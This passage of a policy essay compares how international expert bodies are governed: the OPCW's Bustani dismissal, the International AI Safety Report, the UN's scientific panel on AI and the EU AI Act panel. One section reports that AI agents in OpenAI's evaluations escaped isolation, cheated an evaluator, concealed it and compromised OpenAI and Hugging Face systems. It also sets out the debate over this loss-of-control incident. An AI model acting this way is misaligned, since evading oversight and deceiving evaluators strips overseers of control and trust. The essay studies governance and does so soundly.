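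The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, negligence, a lack of transparency, destroying staff morale and betraying member states' trust. He responded to the charges, but the Conference's decision mentioned none of them and cited only a "lack of confidence" in him that endangered the organisation. He argued that the Conference had bowed to political pressure and that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

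The different ways of counting abstentions decided the outcome. In the Council, 77 percent of the votes cast were against Bustani, which would have been enough under the Conference's rule. In the Conference, only 48 of the 98 states that voted or abstained supported his dismissal, too few to pass under the Council's rule.

Dismissing the Director-General, who would organise a challenge inspection, was thus easier in one respect than stopping a single inspection, because abstentions help an inspection go ahead but did not help him keep his post in the Conference vote. Bustani's case shows that a government can campaign against an official even when the rules make that official's decisions hard to overturn. It does not show that a state removed him to block a challenge inspection, since the recorded charges against him did not concern such inspections.

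Article VIII contains no procedure for dismissing a Director-General. Bustani argued that he therefore could not be dismissed during his term unless he had committed a criminal or similar offence. The OPCW replied that a loss of confidence was an exceptional circumstance and that the Conference had the power to act. It also claimed that members had renewed his appointment only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that members had a year to look for one in 2000, and that they found his replacement in two months.

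### What the tribunal could repair

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also hears employment disputes from other international bodies that accept its jurisdiction. The OPCW objected that its head was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision. The judges rejected both arguments. They held that dismissing an international official is an administrative decision even when the reasons are political. Bustani could not sensibly have used the internal appeal procedure, since his successor would have made the final decision.

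The judges accepted that the Conference had called its special session properly and had broad powers over the organisation. But they held that an appointing body may not end a fixed term at its "unfettered discretion", because that would expose officials to pressure and political change. They saw independence as a protection for the organisation as well as for its staff. They left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after the accused official had a chance to present a defence to an independent and impartial body, which Bustani never had.

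The judges set the dismissal aside in July 2003, almost fifteen months after the vote. Bustani did not ask for his job back. They awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, minus any severance, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the moral injury, which he intended to give to an OPCW programme for developing countries. The OPCW, rather than the government that had led the campaign, had to pay the award. The judges did not rule on the alleged threat to withhold money, because they had already found the dismissal unlawful on other grounds.

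The ruling gave later Directors-General a legal argument and some financial protection, but it could not ensure that they would stay in office during a dispute. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, points out that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. A court can compensate a dismissed head for lost salary, but someone else may be making the decisions by the time it rules.

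Better protection would have to apply before a dismissal takes effect. A treaty could list the grounds for removal, require an independent hearing first, and count abstentions as votes to keep the head. It could also copy the International Narcotics Control Board, where governments can dismiss a member only if the Board recommends it. These rules would make it harder to remove an incompetent head, so the treaty might need a way to suspend the head briefly during an investigation.

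### Pressure through the budget

Protection against dismissal does not prevent an organization from losing its funding. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, mainly because the United States had not paid its contributions. Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

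These reports do not show that the United States was trying to influence a particular inspection or remove Dallafior. But the convention gives the organisation little leverage over a large contributor that pays late. A member loses its vote only when it owes at least the amount due from it for the previous two full years, and the Conference can still let it vote if it failed to pay for reasons beyond its control.

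A shortage of money could also prevent a challenge inspection. In Tucker's scenario, the OPCW's only separate fund for one was an account for analysing samples, so it would have had to cut routine inspections to pay for the rest. Under Part X, a state may ask the Director-General before making a request whether the secretariat can act immediately. If not, the state may decide not to make the request, and the Council will have nothing to vote on.

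## The International AI Safety Report: a chair and a panel of government nominees

The International AI Safety Report regularly surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. Its chair is a scientist who decides what to publish, with advice from government nominees. This reverses the arrangement at the OPCW, where scientists advise a Director-General who answers to governments. The chair has more authority over the report's text than any chair described so far has over a board's findings, but he cannot halt a model or inspect a laboratory, and the report contains no policy recommendations.

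### The commission at Bletchley Park

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed a global expert panel to publish a report on the state of AI science. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments assess climate research. He announced that every country had promised to nominate experts and that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, would be the chair.

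The 28 countries and the European Union agreed to support the report, but the UK commissioned Bengio and undertook to set up the secretariat, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK also wrote the rules on its own.

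### What the chair decides alone

Those rules are the "principles and procedures" in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which has 33 short paragraphs. They make the chair responsible for the whole report. He makes the final decisions on its scope, who writes it, and its content and wording. He also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers.

The Expert Advisory Panel advises Bengio, and its members comment on drafts. Each country at the summit nominates one member, as do the EU and the UN. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined later. The panel must meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding. The procedures set no quorum or voting rule because the panel has no decisions to vote on.

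They also do not require members to serve in a personal capacity. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, includes many academics, but also France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony Group. It matters less if a serving official takes instructions on this panel than on the Human Rights Committee, where she would have one of eighteen votes, because here she can only try to persuade Bengio.

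When members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for consensus. If the panel's meetings do not produce it, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version. Those who still object cannot delay publication, but the chair must let them have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The secretariat recruits the writers on the chair's behalf, assembles the panel with the governments, collects the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the chair on whom to appoint and how to make the text suit policymakers. This work gives it some influence, because the way it condenses comments from thirty governments affects which ones the chair notices. The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists nine secretariat staff from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and five from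 Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio belongs to. Some of his staff therefore do not work for the British government.

### Conflicts of interest and replacing the chair

The procedures address conflicts of interest in only one principle, that reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. They do not require contributors to declare their finances and have no rule on recusal.

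At first, Bengio added a stricter rule of his own. He left private-sector representatives out of the May 2024 interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), "to avoid conflicts of interest". The reference list also marks with an asterisk works published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. However, Bengio invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition because they had driven most of the recent advances and had researched the risks.

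Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of the January 2025 report, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. Companies now comment on the same consolidated draft as the government nominees, and the writers use the comments "where appropriate". The published lists show reviewers' employers, but not whether academic advisers own shares in these companies.

The procedures set no term of office for the chair, no grounds for dismissing him and no method of choosing a successor, and they name no deputy. The panel has no power to remove him. Since the UK commissioned Bengio, it could presumably end the commission, and the procedures would not require it to give him a reason or a hearing.

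Panel members depend on whoever nominated them. The procedures call for a review of the membership after each summit, and governments do change their nominees. The American member was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department in January 2025 and his colleague Abby Warren by July. The procedures do not specify who pays the chair, the writers and the panel.

Bengio wrote in the interim report that the UK's agreement to the writers' "complete independence" had been important to him. His control of the final text helps protect that independence, but the procedures do not forbid ministers from giving him instructions. The chemical weapons treaty does include such a ban for the OPCW's staff.

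The document was also meant to be temporary. It covered only the first report, in its interim and full versions, and called for a review before any later ones. The UK government web page that carries it, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records a new list of panel members in July 2025 but no revision of the procedures. The 2026 report still gives the chair "ultimate responsibility".

### Ireland's dissent

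Bengio delivered the interim report about six months after the summit, with contributions from 75 experts. The report noted disagreement from only one of the 32 panel members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would take less notice of a text that made the future look bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the supply of information, and to cover human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

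Neither of the two full reports has a section for differing views. The nominees may have been satisfied, or they may have seen little use in an appendix. But the experts wrote in the first full report that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major".

### Updates between editions

The writers finished the first full report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results showing that its new model, o3, did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note at the front of *International AI Safety Report*. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments, and he admitted that he had until recently thought one of o3's results out of reach. The note also covers R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek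 released in January.

The chair could quickly correct a text by 96 experts by adding a note, without reopening the text, but a note could not keep a yearly report current for long. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that the field can change significantly within months and sometimes weeks. In October 2025 the team issued the first "Key Update", a shorter report on new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight of AI. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

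The 2024 procedures do not mention such updates. The chair and his team could start publishing them, with the panel giving technical feedback as before. If governments had needed to approve every text, they would probably have had to agree first on whether to publish updates.

### The second report and the American withdrawal

The second full report, with over 100 contributing experts, appeared in February 2026. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, its scope narrowed to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first report had covered. One reason was to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. Seoighe had asked in 2024 for more about society and rights, but the second report covered them less, although it added a section on risks to human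 autonomy.

The February report lists 29 nominating countries, down from 30 in the October update, and the United States is not among them. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content or been withdrawing from international commitments in general, since it also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

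The refusal did not delay the report, which was published in time for that month's AI summit in India. Formally, the United States had nothing to sign, since every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped to write it. But panel members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, and the report now has no official to do so in the United States, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based.

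### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Sunak borrowed the IPCC's idea of an international scientific assessment but not its method of approval. At the IPCC, scientists in working groups review the published research and write long reports. Representatives of 195 governments must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Pouget and colleagues, the process usually takes five to seven years, but governments that have taken part find it easier to use the findings in their policies.

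Suppose a draft summary states that current safeguards "cannot reliably" stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. At a body run like the IPCC, a government with a large AI industry could ask for "may not always" instead, and the sentence would not be final until the delegations agreed on the wording. Under Bengio's procedures, that government's nominee could send him the same request, but he could refuse it, and the nominee could then have her objection noted.

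Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Bengio does not have to make such compromises, and he has been much faster, publishing a full report within fifteen months of his appointment and another about a year later. Line-by-line approval explains only part of the difference in speed, because the IPCC's five to seven years cover its entire process and the AI report has a narrower subject.

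States have less of a stake in a text they did not approve. A government that negotiated every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it as somebody else's opinion, but one that only sent comments can withdraw, as the United States did. Approval does not guarantee commitment, though, since the United States left the Paris agreement despite decades of approved climate summaries.

*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, proposes a compromise for the UN's panel. An advisory council could change the wording of a report, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. The council would aim to approve the final text by consensus, but could also approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. On a council of 32 members, an amendment would need 22 votes if everyone voted. No single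 government could then rewrite or block a sentence, though a large enough bloc could still weaken it.

Pouget and colleagues would prefer two reports: a broad one produced by the UN over several years with its member states closely involved, and a narrow annual one on advanced AI written by independent scientists. Some of them had a stake in the question. Kwan Yee Ng, for example, also helped write Bengio's report. But they criticise that report too, because the group of countries involved is small and mostly wealthy and because it has no way to use companies' unpublished data.

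### One chair and one host

Because the chair has this much control, the choice of chair matters a great deal. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has dismissed such fears. As chair, LeCun could have picked different writers and a different scope under the same procedures, and governments might have received a much calmer report.

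Bengio has chosen advisers who disagree with each other. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of those fears. The reports also set out disputes among researchers, as the procedures require. But as chair, he selects the advisers and can overrule them. The only check he cannot override is a panel member's right to have her dissent noted.

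The report depends just as heavily on Britain. The UK commissioned the chair, supplies most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. This arrangement continued after Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in 2024, but no rule requires future governments to maintain it. An open licence lets others reuse the text, but they would need new staff and money to continue the report. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible new hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. They saw drawbacks in each, such as the science council's weaker funding.

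The procedures could reduce some of this dependence without giving states control over the text. They could set a fixed term for the chair and name a deputy. They could also let the UK dismiss the chair only on the panel's recommendation, a safeguard like the one at the International Narcotics Control Board.

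## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created a panel of 40 experts to assess AI for all governments. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose procedures give him final authority over its text. The resolution that created the UN panel gives its co-chairs only one task of their own, hearing governments' views in the Assembly.

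### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus. Panel members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people to the Assembly, which appoints them. The Secretary-General must consider expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The resolution does not exclude government officials, and the panel's *Panel Members* lists government among the members' backgrounds.

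The panel's main task is to write an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also write thematic briefs, which are shorter reports on single subjects, when it thinks they are needed. It does not cover military AI. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can set out the evidence on a safety measure but cannot tell governments to adopt it. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that the same resolution created.

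Members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year, but the resolution gives governments no power to amend or approve a report, which they do line by line at the climate panel.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them.

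### Forty names for forty seats

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel in September and October 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them. Dig.watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had requested the recorded vote and called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

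States were given exactly as many names as there were seats, whereas they choose among rival candidates for the Human Rights Committee. The Assembly formally appoints the panel, but the Secretary-General made the real selection. This makes it harder for governments to trade votes for their own candidates. It also gives one official and his staff great influence over the panel's outlook, since criteria such as "outstanding expertise" could have justified many different lists of 40 from so many applicants.

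The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany each have two members, the maximum for any country, even though the United States opposed the panel. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

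### No published rules of procedure

The resolution sets no quorum or voting rule for the panel. It also does not specify whether the co-chairs may choose the subject of a brief, decide who drafts it or approve the final text without a vote. A board would normally settle such questions in its rules of procedure. At the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states adopts those rules.

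Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* why the panel started without rules. The bloc wanted governments to have a small role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution. Oweke says the co-chairs and vice-chairs must now both write and administer the rules. The panel does not appear to have published any by early December 2026.

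The co-chairs may have more power than the resolution suggests. They help write the rules that would limit their power, and until those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the other members' agreement. The members could object to a co-chair's decision, but the resolution gives them no formal way to overturn it.

### Who can remove a member

Resolution 79/325 does not mention removal, and it has no rule for replacing a member who leaves. Members are "experts on mission", the UN's term for people who carry out tasks for it without joining its staff. This status partly settles the question of removal, because the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002) apply to all such experts.

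The regulations hold experts accountable to the UN for performing their duties properly. An official commentary adds that the Secretary-General or the appointing authority "could terminate an assignment". The commentary is not legally binding, and it specifies no grounds for termination, no right to a hearing and no vote by the expert's colleagues. On the International Narcotics Control Board, by contrast, governments can dismiss a member only if the Board recommends it.

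One of the conduct rules requires experts to avoid public statements that may reflect badly on their independence and impartiality, and the commentary leaves the UN to judge which statements do. The rule could easily become a pretext for a complaint against a member who criticised a powerful government or company in an interview. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* records that in December 2000, before adopting the regulations, the Assembly asked how the draft might affect the independence of expert bodies and how the UN would hold experts accountable.

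States can also end the panel without dismissing any members. During a review of UN digital policy planned for 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The members' terms end in February 2029.

### The preliminary report

The panel finished its first report about three months after its first meeting. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The co-chairs "facilitated" this work, a more modest role than Bengio's at the Safety Report.

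The preliminary report, published in July 2026, covers far more than catastrophic risk. It describes AI that helps radiologists find breast cancer earlier, and a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The panel also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

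The report mostly describes policy options, but it calls a UN-based platform for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". This comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which hosts the panel. The platform may still be a good idea, since the report lists existing forums and describes each as too narrow or irregular.

The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The report does not identify who disagreed or about what. A government's nominee to the Safety Report can insist on a note recording an objection, as Ireland's did in 2024. The resolution gives UN panel members no such right, even though the panel describes its own mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement.

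### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The panel's first thematic brief dealt with an incident that nobody outside the companies involved knew about when the members completed the July report. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around the restrictions meant to isolate them. They communicated between test runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states that no human directed the individual steps.

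Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The panel published its brief two months later, on 21 September.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. Its immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. The panel's members considered another possibility more serious, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and they warned that stopping these agents does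 not show that people can control more capable ones.

Two months is fast for an international scientific body, whose reports usually take years. The panel could also change its plans. In July it listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance among the likely subjects of its briefs, but the first brief was about AI agents. The resolution made both the speed and the change easier by letting the panel issue briefs as it sees fit, without asking governments first.

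The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" during the week when world leaders gathered at the UN, and it expects to post updated versions later. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Accepting less scrutiny for a faster release is reasonable because the panel can correct the text, provided that readers notice the corrections.

The members also had to wait for others to investigate. They relied on disclosures by the two companies, other research and an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates advanced AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account than the July disclosure, came out on 26 August, less than four weeks before the brief. The panel has no right to demand documents, so it cannot reliably publish a detailed assessment until a company chooses to disclose what happened. If OpenAI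 had released its account in December, the panel would have had to publish a less detailed brief or wait.

The panel also could not have stopped the agents if it had learned of them in May. It can only issue warnings, and has no power to order a halt, enter a laboratory or question an employee. The rapporteur of the Human Rights Committee can at least ask a government to delay an execution, and the OPCW can send inspectors. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were looking into the incident.

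The panel has not disclosed who proposed the subject, who wrote the first draft or how the members approved the text. The subject suited Bengio, who has long warned about loss of control and who spoke for the panel in its press release. Two days later he attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security as the panel's co-chair. A co-chair can become the panel's public voice without any formal power over its findings, and most governments will hear from the co-chair long before they read a brief.

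### Misaligned agents or careless companies

The brief's emphasis soon drew criticism. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say an agent will take a harmful shortcut if a company gives it a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach that goal and enforces few rules. They therefore see the incident as an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight, and argue that treating it as a new technical problem shifts blame from the company to its model.

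Tucker and his co-authors also object to the brief's language. The brief says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind. But they point out that it also compares the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning" in people and describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for their group. They regard what the agents write as merely plausible output, given the model's training data and the situation. They would rely more on legal liability, which does not require settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

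The disagreement matters because each explanation requires a different response. If training produces agents that hide their actions, researchers need to change the training, because better security may fail against more capable agents. If OpenAI simply neglected its security, regulators and courts already know how to deal with negligence. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who focus on the behaviour of "rogue" agents will make the company's defence for it.

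However, the two explanations can both be true, and the panel did address the second. It listed the missing cybersecurity practices first among its lessons, and its brief attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment. The brief also discusses liability and its difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. The critics' explanation is also incomplete, because OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to deceive an evaluator. How its training and test conditions led them to do so is a technical problem worth studying.

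The criticism of the panel's choice of case is harder to answer. A panel of 40 people from many disciplines could have started with AI and child safety, or with the mistranslation of medical instructions. There are good reasons to start with a serious new incident, but the panel has not published a method for choosing its subjects.

### Interests and donors

The same research group had questioned the panel's independence in July. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interests. In its report, the panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. It does not say how much they gave, whether any conditions applied, or how much was money rather than help in kind.

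Resolution 79/325 provides no fee for members and asks the UN to support them within its existing resources. It also encourages voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without its donors. Publishing the donors' names may satisfy the resolution's wording, but readers need the amounts to judge how much the panel would lose if one donor withdrew.

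Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this shows that anyone has captured the panel, but they suspect its priorities reflect its membership. Frontier AI and catastrophic risk receive more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. The critics also find it inconsistent that the report warns about developers assessing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

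The critics' complaint about disagreement is the most convincing, because the panel could easily address it. Forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree about AI, and governments would learn more from a clear account of their disputes than from an agreed text. The critics want the panel to publish records of its deliberations, along with how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and how confident it is in each finding.

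They ask for published declarations of conflicts of interest and a standing committee with rules on recusal. Other scientific bodies offer models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The climate panel has a standing committee that reviews declarations in confidence.

The UN's general regulations already contain a rule on recusal. An expert may not help manage a business, or hold a financial interest in one, if the expert or the business could profit from the expert's UN position. Experts in that situation must give up the financial interest or withdraw from the matter. The Secretary-General may request a financial statement but must keep it confidential. This resembles the climate panel's approach, except that UN officials, rather than a committee, make the final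 judgement about a conflict.

These rules matter because, by Oweke's count, four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. If one of them owned shares in a rival of OpenAI, she might have to sell them or stay out of a brief that could damage OpenAI's business. An employee with no shares and no management role might not fall under the rule, even though her promotion could depend on pleasing her employer. Outsiders cannot check how the UN handles either case without published declarations or a public record of recusals.

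The dispute sharpened on 25 September, four days after the brief came out, when the British newspaper Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). The investigation reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed, and linked those donors to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

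A tie to a company's funder does not show which way a finding might lean. An investor would probably want a mild report on OpenAI, while a philanthropist who funds research on catastrophic risk might welcome an alarming one. The September brief was hardly favourable to OpenAI. But the critics had asked for itemised declarations in July, and if the panel had published them then, readers could have weighed these ties when the brief appeared.

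The critics disclose connections of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article ends with a note about this.

### The panel and its secretariat

In its September press release, the panel stated that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that its findings need no UN review or approval. This answers one of the questions Tucker and colleagues raised in July, whether governments or UN officials filter the panel's reports. The press release describes how the panel operates, but the resolution does not guarantee this independence. Nor does the oath that members take as experts on mission, which forbids instructions from governments and other sources "external to the Organization" but not from within the UN.

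The secretariat's structure gives the panel some practical protection. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters, so the officials who coordinate the secretariat do not supervise their work on the text. Nine other UN staff support the panel as "rapporteurs", but they are not members in charge of a case, as the word can mean elsewhere.

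The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, under Amandeep Gill, coordinates the panel. According to Oweke, member states knew that UN agencies compete for donors and for control of AI policy, and they were unwilling to give this office the job. They also wanted the panel to draw on a group of many agencies and to receive only administrative and logistical help. The panel now says the secretariat's role includes "other substantive support" when the members ask for it.

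The office also raises the panel's funds and has its own policy aims. Tucker and colleagues therefore propose a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, and pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular report. Pooled funding would protect the panel's independence more than another declaration would. Even if the secretariat cannot edit findings, it can delay a meeting or leave a working group without staff, and its managers know which donors they will have to approach next year.

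### The council of states that Oxford researchers proposed

The panel could have had much closer ties to governments. In March 2025 a first draft of the resolution proposed an elected advisory committee of 40 people and an expert committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed replacing the advisory committee with a council of 40 states, which would approve the list of experts and the annual report. This is the Oxford compromise, under which governments could change a report's wording only by a two-thirds majority.

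A single government could add a dissenting footnote to a report. If the 40 states could not reach consensus and all of them voted, approval would take 27 votes, so 14 states could block the report. Those 14 might include countries with large AI industries and others that depend on them for investment. Under resolution 79/325, by contrast, 14 governments can object to a report but cannot block it.

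The Oxford plan would have limited the experts' outside ties more strictly than the UN did. It excluded people with current ties to industry or government from the expert committee and allowed at most three experts with industry ties in each of four working groups. It also encouraged the experts to include every credible position in their reports, which might have prevented the complaint that the panel smoothed over disagreement. The experts would have had less inside knowledge of how companies build and test their models, although an industry council could have supplied some of it.

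Under the Oxford plan, urgent reports would have bypassed the council. A working group could have published a draft as soon as it approved the text, then a final version after consulting the expert committee. The group's chair would have made the final decision on the subject. A brief on the OpenAI incident could therefore have appeared about as quickly under either design, but under the Oxford plan it would have been clear who chose the topic.

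## The European Union's scientific panel for the AI Act

The European Union's scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The office can demand documents from a company, which the UN panel cannot do, and the scientific panel may ask it to use that power. The panel can also send the office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. But the office helps run the panel's secretariat and can dismiss its members, so the experts depend on the officials they may have to warn.

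*Article 68* of the Act requires the European Commission to set up the panel and choose its experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which needed the member states' approval, contains the detailed rules.

### Sixty experts from thirty countries or more

The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and closed the call that September. In its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), it asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in at least one relevant field, such as testing models or assessing cyber risks. The Commission set the number of seats at 60, the most the regulation allows. Experts serve two-year terms, which the Commission may renew. Qualified applicants who don't get a seat go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can fill vacancies.

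At least four-fifths of the experts, or 48 of 60, must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, the three non-EU members of the European Economic Area. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one expert and may have no more than three. The Commission may leave a country out if it has no qualified applicant, or if including one of its nationals would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

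*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) reports that member states used their vote on the regulation to press for these quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act negotiations, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exceptions and choose on merit.

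The European Commission lists 60 members of the panel, of whom 49 are nationals of EU countries, Norway or Iceland. All 27 EU countries are represented. The other 11 members include two each from the United States, Britain and Canada. Readers can't tell from the list whether the nationality quotas kept out better candidates, because the Commission publishes details only of the people it appointed.

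One of the Canadians, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, though he does not chair this one. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion about a risk, governments should therefore not treat that as three wholly independent opinions.

### Contracts, shares and declarations

During their terms, experts may not work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They also may not have a contract with such a company if the contract could affect their independence. Experts may presumably still pay for a chatbot subscription, but officials must decide harder cases, such as a paid contract to test a model for weaknesses.

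Zenner points out that many of the best researchers have such contracts or receive research grants from industry. He would accept this if enough other members had no such ties and the group as a whole was impartial. The regulation is stricter and requires each expert to be independent. This is the better rule for a panel that works through rapporteurs, since a member with a conflict of interest might write the first draft.

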